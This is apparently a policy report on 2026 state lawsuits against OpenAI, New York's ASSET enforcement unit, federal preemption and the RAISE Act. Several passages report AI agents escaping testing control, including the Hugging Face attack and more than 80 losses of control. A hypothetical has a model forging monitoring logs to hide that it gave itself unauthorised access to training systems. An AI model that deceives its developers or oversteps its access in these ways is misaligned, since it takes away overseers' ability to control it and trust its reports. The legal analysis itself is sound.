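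On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. The 83-page complaint treats ChatGPT as a defective product and names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant, according to The Next Web (2026). Florida's deceptive practices act allows claims against company officers who directed or knowingly permitted deception. In September, Uthmeier asked the court to halt ChatGPT's development during the case. He is also criminally investigating ChatGPT's alleged role in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Prosecutors have reviewed chat logs in which the suspect asked about weapons, timing and places on campus.

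The states then turned to the Hugging Face attack. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general led by Iowa's demanded answers from OpenAI. The same coalition told the company to preserve evidence. California began a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

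Paxton sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October, nine days after the eight states did. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he relied on the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and the SCOPE Act, a Texas law about children's online safety. He wants up to $10,000 per violation and an order keeping minors off ChatGPT. He also wants a court-appointed expert to have to approve new models, Smalley (2026) reported in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*. Paxton was then in a close race for the US Senate. Musk, whose xAI competes with OpenAI, was helping to fund his campaign, Klibanoff (2026) reported in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*. The race and Musk's funding are a reason to doubt that the number of suits in October is typical, though they don't make the claims wrong.

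California's suit came on 16 November, the day before James announced her unit. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. Unlike the October suits, his case is mainly about how OpenAI tests its models. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Bonta's lawyers wrote that OpenAI had recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. They say the alleged failures were deceptive as well as dangerous because the company had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control.

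Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He has a point, because Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged incidents in which their agents entered the open web and did dangerous things, and none of the twelve suits is against either company. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, reportedly sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on the day the eight states sued.

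### A baseline for 2027

The table counts the state lawsuits and publicly known investigations described above, up to the day James announced the unit. It includes the August inquiry led by Iowa, although that began with a letter rather than a subpoena. It leaves out Pennsylvania's action because a state department, rather than the attorney general, can bring a licensing case.

| Period in 2026 | Lawsuits | Lawsuits, with the eight of 14 October counted as one | Investigations |
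|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| July to 17 November | 10 | 3 | 2 |

The number of lawsuits rose from two to ten between the two periods, but eight of the ten belonged to a single coordinated filing. If those eight count as one, the rise is from two to three. Anyone who wants to test the forecast at the end of 2027 should decide beforehand whether to count each suit or treat a coordinated filing as one, since another such filing could by itself double the number of suits.

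Eleven of the twelve suits are against OpenAI, so the 2026 figures show how many states were willing to sue one prominent developer and are weak evidence of the risk to other companies. Six suits against six different companies would be a lower total, but would give most companies more reason to worry. The Hugging Face attack probably also accounts for part of the autumn's activity. It was the main subject of both investigations in the second period and of California's suit, and the eight states also cited it. If there is no incident on that scale in 2027, attorneys general may open fewer new cases even if they are just as interested in AI.

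The count is certainly too low. It leaves out confidential investigations and out-of-court settlements, and if Buchalter's lawyers are right, it will also miss many cases that aren't recognised as AI cases. A state that sues landlords over rent-setting software, for example, would file a price-fixing case, which might not appear in a list of AI lawsuits. Cases against deployers are the most likely to be missed, because a suit against a lender may not be as obviously about AI as one against OpenAI. The count also excludes the dozens of private suits against OpenAI, although evidence from them could help the states.

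The public record for 2025 is too thin to give a comparable figure. It includes the Massachusetts settlement and the Texas demands, but smaller cases from that year are easy to miss. Still, the type of action changed fairly clearly. In August 2025 a large group of attorneys general sent AI companies a letter with no specific demands, and by June 2026 a group of almost the same size had subpoenaed one of those companies.

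### The September letter to Congress

Twenty-six attorneys general asked Congress on 23 September 2026 to regulate the AI industry immediately. The signers came from 24 states, including New York, and from the District of Columbia and American Samoa, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). They wrote that the Hugging Face attack would probably have been a crime if a person had carried it out. They also blamed the way developers train their models, saying that rewarding a model for reaching its goal can lead it to take reckless measures to get there.

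The signers want expert-led federal oversight of safety testing, with consistent benchmarks. They also want the government to lead the response to incidents and publish its findings, and they want international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence. They asked that the law preserve state AI laws and let state officials enforce the federal rules. This last request matters most for the forecast, because attorneys general who ask for more power to enforce AI rules presumably expect to use it.

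Raoul's office called the coalition bipartisan, but Oklahoma's was the only Republican-led state office to join the 24 offices that Democrats held at the time, all of which signed. The August coalition on Hugging Face was entirely Republican, and seven of the eight suits in October came from Republicans. Both parties are therefore interested in AI, but they have often acted separately. The exception is the investigation James leads, whose coalition of 42 offices must include both parties because neither held that many.

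Signing a letter also takes little effort. Most of the 26 signers had not sued an AI company by mid-November, and only Arizona and California had both signed the letter and sued OpenAI. The letter is useful evidence of how many offices might join a multistate action, but much weaker evidence that any one of them will start a case.

### What a standing unit could still change

The law firms can accept all of this and still think the ASSET unit matters. Their best argument is that a standing team may affect how many cases the states bring, how fast they move and how well they understand the technology. New York is a good place to look for such an effect because its investigation of OpenAI had produced no lawsuit five months after the subpoena, and a case that involves 42 states and covers everything from advertising to health data could use more staff.

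California's complaint lists eight lawyers under Bonta's name. If New York's cases need teams of that size, a small unit could run only one or two at a time and would add only modestly to the total number of cases. California also moved quickly without announcing a special AI unit. It sued less than seven weeks after the September subpoena. This weakens the firms' argument about speed, at least for offices with California's resources.

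It is stronger on technical depth. Bonta's lawyers complained that OpenAI had answered their subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An investigator who knows how a developer records its test runs could ask for particular logs and would notice if some were missing. The October suits have a similar weakness. Zweifel-Keegan observed that they draw on the same limited evidence, such as chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts. Finding new facts is harder for outside counsel than filing the same complaint in eight courts.

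Technical staff would also be useful after a state wins in court. If a court grants Arkansas's request, OpenAI could not resume testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirmed that its safeguards work. The attorney general's office would need someone who could judge whether the monitors were right.

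## The objections to state enforcement and whether federal law could stop it

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding the states' AI laws, and the three leading bills on frontier AI would leave stronger state laws in place. President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025, which some news reports describe as a ban on state enforcement, cannot cancel a state law by itself. Even if Congress overrode the state laws written specifically for AI, most of the lawsuits that states filed in 2026 could probably continue, because they rely on general consumer protection laws.

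### The argument for one national rulebook

Trump made the main objection to state enforcement in his order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. He also objected that some state laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate business beyond the state's borders. He wanted Congress to set one "minimally burdensome" national standard.

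A developer usually offers the same model in every state, so it spends extra time and money when state laws differ. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's law and a bill that Illinois legislators passed in 2026 give them 72 hours, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. A company in all three states will probably organise its work around the shorter deadline. New York's legislators would then in effect set the rule for the whole country, although most Americans can't vote there.

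For companies that train the largest models, though, "50 regimes" is an exaggeration. FPF's analysis compares only three state measures of this kind, and their structures are similar. The RAISE Act also burdens start-ups less, because its heaviest duties fall on large developers. The complaint is more convincing for deployers, since a bank or an employer may face different rules on chatbots and automated hiring in each state. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that states were passing more AI laws six months after the order, although legislators had replaced some of their broadest proposals with narrower ones.

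Lawsuits can also create a patchwork. If a judge in Arkansas stopped OpenAI from testing its most advanced models and a judge in Idaho did not, the Arkansas order would control the company's research, because a developer does not train a separate model for each state. This is a better objection to state enforcement than the number of statutes, and it would still apply if every AI statute were repealed.

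Meanwhile the federal government has become stricter. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) described a remarkable shift in what Trump's officials said about AI after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by December the White House had given frontier developers until the end of that month to hire outside safety auditors. People can still argue for a single rulebook, but their argument no longer depends on keeping regulation light.

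### Age checks and confidential incident reports

Reclaim The Net, a website that covers online censorship and surveillance, objects to the ASSET unit on privacy and free speech grounds. It argues that child safety rules can require age checks and that the public cannot see companies' incident reports.

Child safety rules raise a concern about age checks because a chatbot company cannot switch off a feature for children unless it knows which users are children. It therefore has to check or estimate the age of adults as well. Adults may then have to show identification before they ask a chatbot about an illness or a divorce, and the company acquires records that a hacker could steal. James's unit will enforce both the child safety rules and the state's data security law, so it could press a company to collect sensitive data and later penalise it for losing them.

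Federal preemption would not remove this problem. Arizona and Arkansas faulted OpenAI's age checks in lawsuits under general consumer protection laws. Trump also told the advisers drafting a federal framework to leave lawful state child safety protections alone.

Keeping incident reports confidential has some advantages, because a report detailed enough to help a regulator might also help an attacker, and a company may write more frankly if its competitors will not read it. But if the DFS office receives a serious report and the ASSET unit does nothing, the public may never find out. Federal oversight would not necessarily fix this, because the main federal draft of 2026 also provided for confidential incident reporting.

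Business groups have argued in court that laws forcing them to disclose information violate their free speech rights, which is almost the reverse of Reclaim The Net's complaint about secrecy. The National Retail Federation, the world's largest retail trade group, sued New York in 2025 over a law that requires shops to tell customers when an algorithm has used their data to set a price. According to Insurance Journal's *Retailers Sue New York to Block Algorithmic Pricing Law* (2025), the group called the required warnings "misleading and ominous" and said they violated its members' First Amendment rights.

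Musk's social media company X made a similar argument against James over New York's "Stop Hiding Hate" Act. Justia's *X Alleges New York’s “Stop Hiding Hate” Act Impinges Free Speech* explains that X had already defeated the reporting provisions of a California law that X considered almost identical. The federal appeals court for the western states held that those provisions probably forced companies to speak on non-commercial subjects, and California agreed to a permanent injunction against them. The court's ruling does not bind courts in New York, but a frontier developer could cite it against the RAISE Act.

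Such a challenge could be serious. Courts tend to allow laws that make companies state plain facts about a product, but the frontier AI laws require more. Lawyers at Alston & Bird noted that California's version covers information that companies have traditionally kept internal, such as risk assessments and plans for reducing risks. If New York responded to Reclaim The Net by publishing the incident reports, the companies might have a stronger argument that the state was forcing them to speak.

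### How preemption works

Preemption comes from the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme. It requires a valid federal law, not just a president's policy preference. That law is usually a statute passed by Congress or a regulation that an agency issued under a power Congress gave it.

A court then has to decide whether the federal law displaces the state one. Congress may say so directly, as it did in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. If the statute doesn't address the question, a company can argue that it cannot obey both laws, or that the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. It can also argue that Congress regulated the subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state law.

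Someone has to argue in court that federal law preempts the state law. A company can raise preemption as a defence when an attorney general sues it, or it can sue first and ask for an injunction, a court order that stops the state from enforcing the law. The federal government can also sue. Until a court rules against the state, its attorney general can normally keep enforcing the law.

A court can also strike down a state law that directly violates the Constitution, for example by restricting free speech. Unlike preemption, this argument does not require a federal statute. The challenges to state AI laws in 2026 have mostly relied on it.

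### What the executive order can do

Trump's order instructs federal officials. It does not ban states from enforcing their AI laws, although Fox-Sowell's article on James's new unit described it that way. A president has no authority to repeal a New York statute or to tell New York's attorney general which cases to bring.

Trump told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. The department did so on 9 January 2026 in a staff memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The Commerce Department had until 11 March to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including at least those that make AI models alter truthful outputs or force companies to disclose information unconstitutionally. The RAISE Act's disclosure duties make it an obvious candidate for the list. Commerce missed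 the deadline and still had not released a list when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* appeared, some time after 24 April.

Trump also tried to use federal money to put pressure on states. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband programme. Other agencies had to consider whether they could give certain grants only to states that had no conflicting AI law, or that promised not to enforce one while they received the money. These conditions are the closest the order comes to banning enforcement. A state can keep enforcing its law if it gives up the grant, and it can ask a court whether Congress allowed the agency to attach the condition.

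Two other agencies received instructions about preemption. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, possibly including the RAISE Act. The commission's deadline for starting work runs from the publication of Commerce's list. The commission, which usually regulates telephones, broadcasting and the internet, would also have to show that Congress gave it power over AI models. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. Such a policy statement gives companies the agency's view, but judges don't have to accept it.

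JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes three steps by which the order could affect state law: Commerce refers a law, the Justice Department goes to court, and a judge grants an injunction. The referral is optional because the order lets the task force challenge laws that Commerce has not listed. The Justice Department went to court over Colorado's law before any list was public. A judge must still grant an injunction to stop a state from enforcing its law.

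### The lawsuits over Colorado's and Minnesota's laws

Colorado's statute required developers and deployers to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring. It was the only state AI law that Trump's order named. xAI sued over the law on 9 April 2026, and on 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quoted David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that no one should have to alter a model's truthful output to comply with diversity policies.

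The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The law required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Jenner & Block's lawyers noticed that the department's complaint did not mention effects on other states. The department did not raise the objection to fifty sets of rules in the complaint, although that objection comes first in Trump's order.

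Colorado stopped enforcement before any judge decided whether the law was valid. StateScoop reported that xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked for a pause because legislators might replace the statute, and that the attorney general did not plan to enforce it until he had finished writing the rules. A magistrate judge then protected companies from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) that the state had repealed the law by July, though a new federal proposal still singled it out. The lawsuit was probably not the only reason for the retreat, since governors elsewhere had also resisted broad laws on AI bias.

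Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which generates realistic intimate images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that the ban restricted free speech. The Justice Department filed in support of the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban.

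The judge's main reasons, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, were that xAI had waited about three months after the law passed and had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he also found "without hesitation" that the balance of fairness heavily favoured the state. xAI appealed the same day. Because the ruling depended so much on the company's delay, it is a weak guide to whether a free speech challenge to another AI law would succeed.

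In both cases the department supported a lawsuit xAI had already filed. Alston & Bird's lawyers thought in January that a challenge to the RAISE Act might come soon, but none appears to have been filed by early December. That is only mildly reassuring for James, because the RAISE Act is not yet in force and xAI sued Minnesota only days before that state's law took effect. But a developer that waits until late December would give New York the same argument about delay that worked for Minnesota.

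### The bills in Congress

Congress could block state enforcement, which the order cannot do, but it has repeatedly declined. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most rules that limit or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions.

In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. States could still enforce laws of general application and rules on how companies offer or use AI after release. FPF identifies the RAISE Act and its counterparts in California and Illinois as the laws most at risk. In exchange, the draft would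 impose federal duties on developers, modelled largely on those state laws, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. James could not seek the RAISE Act's penalties, but she and other state attorneys general could seek injunctions under the federal law.

The draft's effect on chatbot laws is harder to predict. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that laws on companion chatbots would remain unaffected. But FPF thought that only a rule about how a company offers a chatbot would probably survive, while a rule requiring the company to change how it trains or tests the underlying model might count as regulating development. New York's restrictions on chatbot features for children could fall into either category, depending on whether a company can comply by changing the app or has to retrain the model.

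Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that he liked its treatment of catastrophic risks but that it did too little to justify stopping states from passing their own safeguards. Bullock called it the best federal framework on frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

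The proposals under consideration in December differ sharply from the June draft. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues reported that none of them would preempt stronger state laws, which they called a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act had apparently gone further toward preemption. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the research institute AVERI praised that version but wanted to ensure it did not displace state laws before their federal replacements were ready.

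Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft would override some state laws, but Anthropic called the override wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A company's draft can't become law unless a member of Congress introduces it, but this one shows that at least one leading developer wants federal law to replace some state law.

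Timing also favours the states. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump can veto what they pass. Only one Republican had backed the SAFE AI Act by early December, and most of its measures would take 18 months to begin. Even if it became law early in 2027, state law would still be the main source of AI regulation that year.

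### The attorneys general's reply

Fox-Sowell reported that James had joined a bipartisan coalition against federal legislation that would have limited states' power to set their own AI safeguards. But the 26 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September do want federal rules, as a minimum that states may exceed.

A week earlier, a group of advocacy organisations including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media made the same request to the Senate in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They warned Congress against giving up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". The fear has a practical basis, because if a federal law cancels state duties on the day it passes and the federal regulator needs a year or more to start work, nobody enforces the rules in between.

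A federal floor would only partly resolve the complaint about fifty sets of rules. Companies would get one set of minimum duties, but New York could still add to them, and each attorney general could read the federal text differently. Congress could reduce that problem by letting states enforce the federal rules without adding their own, but the attorneys general asked for states to be able to add rules. They also have an interest in the outcome, since preemption would take away their powers. Their best evidence is that Congress has debated AI for years without passing a general AI safety law, while states have passed several.

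### Which cases would survive

The table shows how each possible outcome would affect the laws that James's unit will enforce, assuming courts read the June draft as FPF and DLA Piper do.

| Federal outcome | RAISE Act cases | Chatbot law cases | General consumer protection cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 order alone | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| An injunction against one New York AI law | Stop, if that law is the RAISE Act | Stop, if that law covers chatbots | Continue |
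| The Great American AI Act draft | Stop for three years | Mostly continue | Mostly continue |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR or SAFE AI | Continue where New York's rule is stronger | Continue where New York's rule is stronger | Continue |
| Anthropic's draft | Uncertain until the rewrite | Uncertain until the rewrite | Uncertain until the rewrite |

A simple deception case would very likely survive a law like the June draft. Suppose James alleged that a developer told parents its chatbot was safe for teenagers when its own tests showed otherwise. Section 349 applies to every kind of business, so it does not "specifically" regulate model development, and the false statement concerns a product already on sale. The First Amendment would not help the company much either, because it does not protect misleading advertising. As Zweifel-Keegan observed, all eight October suits against OpenAI make a claim of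 this type.

Federal law is more likely to block cases about how a company builds and tests its models, such as California's. If a judge granted Arkansas's or Paxton's request for outside checks on advanced models, the developer could argue that the order regulated model development, regardless of which statute the state sued under. The Supreme Court held in a case about car airbags that a judge can still find that a particular claim conflicts with federal rules when a clause preserves general state law. A state might therefore win penalties for false statements about testing but lose its request to control the tests.

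Whether federal law could stop state enforcement depends largely on the words Congress chooses. In the late 1980s, state attorneys general tried to use ordinary consumer protection laws against misleading airfare advertisements. The Airline Deregulation Act barred states from enforcing laws "relating to" airlines' rates, routes or services, and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that this phrase barred the advertising cases, even though the state laws did not mention airlines. If Congress barred state laws "relating to" AI models, the companies could use that decision against most of the 2026 lawsuits. The June draft uses a narrower phrase, "specifically regulates", which would make that argument much harder.

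If Congress displaced the RAISE Act, James could no longer cite a breach of it as the illegal act in a section 63(12) case. If Congress set testing standards, a developer that met them could answer a claim that its testing was unfair with section 349's defence for complying with federal rules, even if the federal law preempted nothing. The defence would not help a company that had lied about its test results.

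## What New York's laws let the unit do in 2027

From 1 January 2027, the ASSET unit can sue large frontier developers under the RAISE Act, but probably no more than about fifteen companies qualify. Far more companies fall under New York's chatbot laws and its general consumer protection law, section 349. Penalties under those laws could also be larger, because a court may count each affected customer as a separate violation.

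### Who the RAISE Act covers

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment that replaced its text on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Many client alerts still describe the first version. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, for example, gives two alternative tests for a frontier model, but the final text on the New York State Senate's website has only one.

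A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days at full speed to do that many. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

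A small laboratory with a rich parent company counts as "large" because its affiliates' revenue is included. A deployer that adapts someone else's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer, since the definition depends on the computing power that the company itself has used. The Act applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, so it can cover a Chinese developer whose chatbot New Yorkers use. Accredited New York universities are exempt when they do academic research on AI models.

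The DFS office will publish a list of the large frontier developers that register, but until then their number can only be estimated. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are likely candidates, and several Chinese companies may qualify. That suggests between eight and fifteen, but companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use, so the estimate could be off by several in either direction. There are probably even fewer small frontier developers. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run that crosses the threshold costs more than $55 million, which few companies with modest revenue can afford.

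### What these companies must publish and report

Each large frontier developer must publish on its website a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

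The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The company chooses the thresholds, but it must follow its framework, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't, even if no one is hurt. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise. A company that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days.

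When a frontier developer of any size releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report describing the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They can put this information in the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. A company may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

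No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is not a violation if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that is wrong about a model therefore hasn't broken the law if its staff had good grounds for what it said, and the unit would need evidence of what they knew.

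Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the DFS office within 72 hours. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and so does a loss of control. Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true also counts. Deception is the only category that requires no actual harm. It covers a model that tricks its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It does not count if it happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

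It is unclear whether the Act would have required OpenAI to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The attack apparently injured no one, so the duty to report would probably depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much danger the deception revealed. OpenAI also might not have had to report many of the more than 80 losses of control that California's lawyers say it admitted. The unit could still ask whether OpenAI had followed its framework, which must cover models that get around oversight inside the company, so for incidents like these that duty may matter more than the duty to report.

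The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each subsequent one, depending on severity. Private individuals can't sue under the Act. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones also have to report incidents and avoid false statements. James would probably have to use section 63(12), the law on repeated or persistent illegality, against a smaller developer. She would probably also need it to get a court order against a large developer, because the Act's enforcement section provides only for monetary penalties. Both uses seem possible because the Act leaves remedies under other laws intact.

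### How the DFS office and the ASSET unit divide the work

The DFS office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large frontier developers must register by 1 January, listing their owners, New York offices and contact people. They must renew at least every two years and pay a share of the Act's running costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier versions of the bill did not include this charge.

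The DFS office can fine a company that fails to register $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. A year's delay would cost $365,000 plus the unpaid charges, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. But Wiley's lawyers think the attorney general's penalties also cover a missing registration statement, in which case James could seek up to $1 million for the same failure.

The office must review incident reports from companies and may review reports from the public. It also receives, normally every three months, a summary of each large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. These summaries could give officials an early warning, because a developer's staff may use a powerful model for months before its release. The office can write further rules, including on what companies must disclose after an incident.

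The ASSET unit handles the lawsuits but does not automatically receive the incident reports. The DFS office only has to "consider" sending them to the attorney general, and it may take trade secrets and national security into account. If the office withholds a report, the unit might learn of the incident only from a whistleblower. The unit can still read every developer's published framework and transparency reports and compare them with what the developer does.

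Staffing could also slow referrals. Hochul announced the DFS office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). Other department staff were already working on the Act, and the office planned to hire more.

Incident reports are exempt from New York's freedom of information law, and the DFS office will start publishing anonymised totals in 2028. If 2027 passes without a RAISE Act lawsuit, outsiders could therefore infer little about how many incidents occurred that year.

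### A hypothetical incident

Suppose a large frontier developer has registered on time and uses an unreleased model to write code for its research. On Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer notices gaps in the monitoring logs. By 3 p.m. on Tuesday, the safety team has worked out that the model forged log entries during ordinary work to hide that it had given itself access to the computers used to train the company's next model. Nobody is hurt, but the team concludes that the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

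The 72 hours start when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, so its report is due by 3 p.m. on Friday 5 March. California's 15-day limit would give it until 17 March. If people's lives were in imminent danger, the company would also have to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering the danger. The 72-hour report can be short, but it must give the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The company can amend it later.

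In this example the company's executives overrule the safety team and report nothing. On 15 March the company releases a different model and states in its transparency report that none of its models has ever evaded its monitoring. On 12 April an employee describes the incident through James's whistleblower portal. On 20 April the ASSET unit subpoenas the logs and internal messages, giving the company thirty days to produce them. The RAISE Act's enforcement section does not provide for subpoenas, so the unit relies on its powers under section 63(12) and section 349.

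By 20 May the unit has evidence of three violations. The company failed to report the incident, and it made a statement about its management of catastrophic risk that its executives knew was false. It also broke the promise in its framework that staff would stop using any model that deceived them, because engineers kept using this one until 9 March.

If the court treats two of the violations as "subsequent" to the first, the maximum penalty is $7 million, with $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other two. The Act does not define "subsequent", so the company could argue that a violation counts only if it follows an earlier judgment, which would reduce the maximum to $3 million. Either way, the court could award much less. Even $7 million is at most 1.4% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large. If the company had filed its report and told the truth in March,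 only the breach of its framework would remain, with a maximum of $1 million.

The company may also have told paying customers that its models never evaded its monitoring. Under section 349, each deceptive statement to a customer could cost the company up to $5,000, so penalties for 1,400 violations could total the whole $7 million. If the unit could find such statements, it would have a strong reason to include a section 349 claim.

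If James moved as fast as California did against OpenAI, she could file her suit by 8 June 2027. But a company with good lawyers could dispute the subpoena for months, so a suit in the autumn is more realistic. A judgment would probably come after 2027, though a settlement could come sooner.

### The chatbot laws

New York's companion chatbot law has applied since 5 November 2025, according to *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from the Business Council of New York State, a business lobby group. The law covers companies that operate "AI companions", chatbots that simulate a continuing relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted about the user's feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day that an operator fails to respond properly to a user's suicidal thoughts or to disclose that the chatbot is not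 human.

An investigator can gather some of the evidence by opening an account and typing messages that a suicidal person might send. If the chatbot never refers the user to a crisis service, the unit has a simple case without a subpoena. A company might answer that its product is a general assistant and not a companion.

The new law on children's use of chatbots leaves less room for that answer. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) explains that the law covers any generative AI system that a person can talk or write to and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The law exempts chatbots that a company uses only internally. It also exempts those offered solely for customer service, research, technical help or improving efficiency, but only if they cannot discuss anything else. An airline's booking assistant that also helps with homework would not be exempt.

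A company may not offer twelve categories of "unsafe" features to anyone under 18, or to a user whose age it has not checked. Fox Rothschild's lawyers listed several, including outputs that suggest the chatbot is human, claim a relationship with the user or flatter them. The law also prohibits sexually explicit material and encouragement of self-harm. Yanes (2026) reported in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* that companies must offer several ways to verify age, and at least one must not depend solely on a government ID. They must also delete the age data after checking it, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

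James can seek up to $25,000 per violation. She can also ask a court to order the company to destroy data it collected unlawfully and any AI models it trained on that data. For a developer, losing a model could be far more expensive than any fine under the RAISE Act. A deployer that licenses its model risks less from such an order because it may not have trained any models itself.

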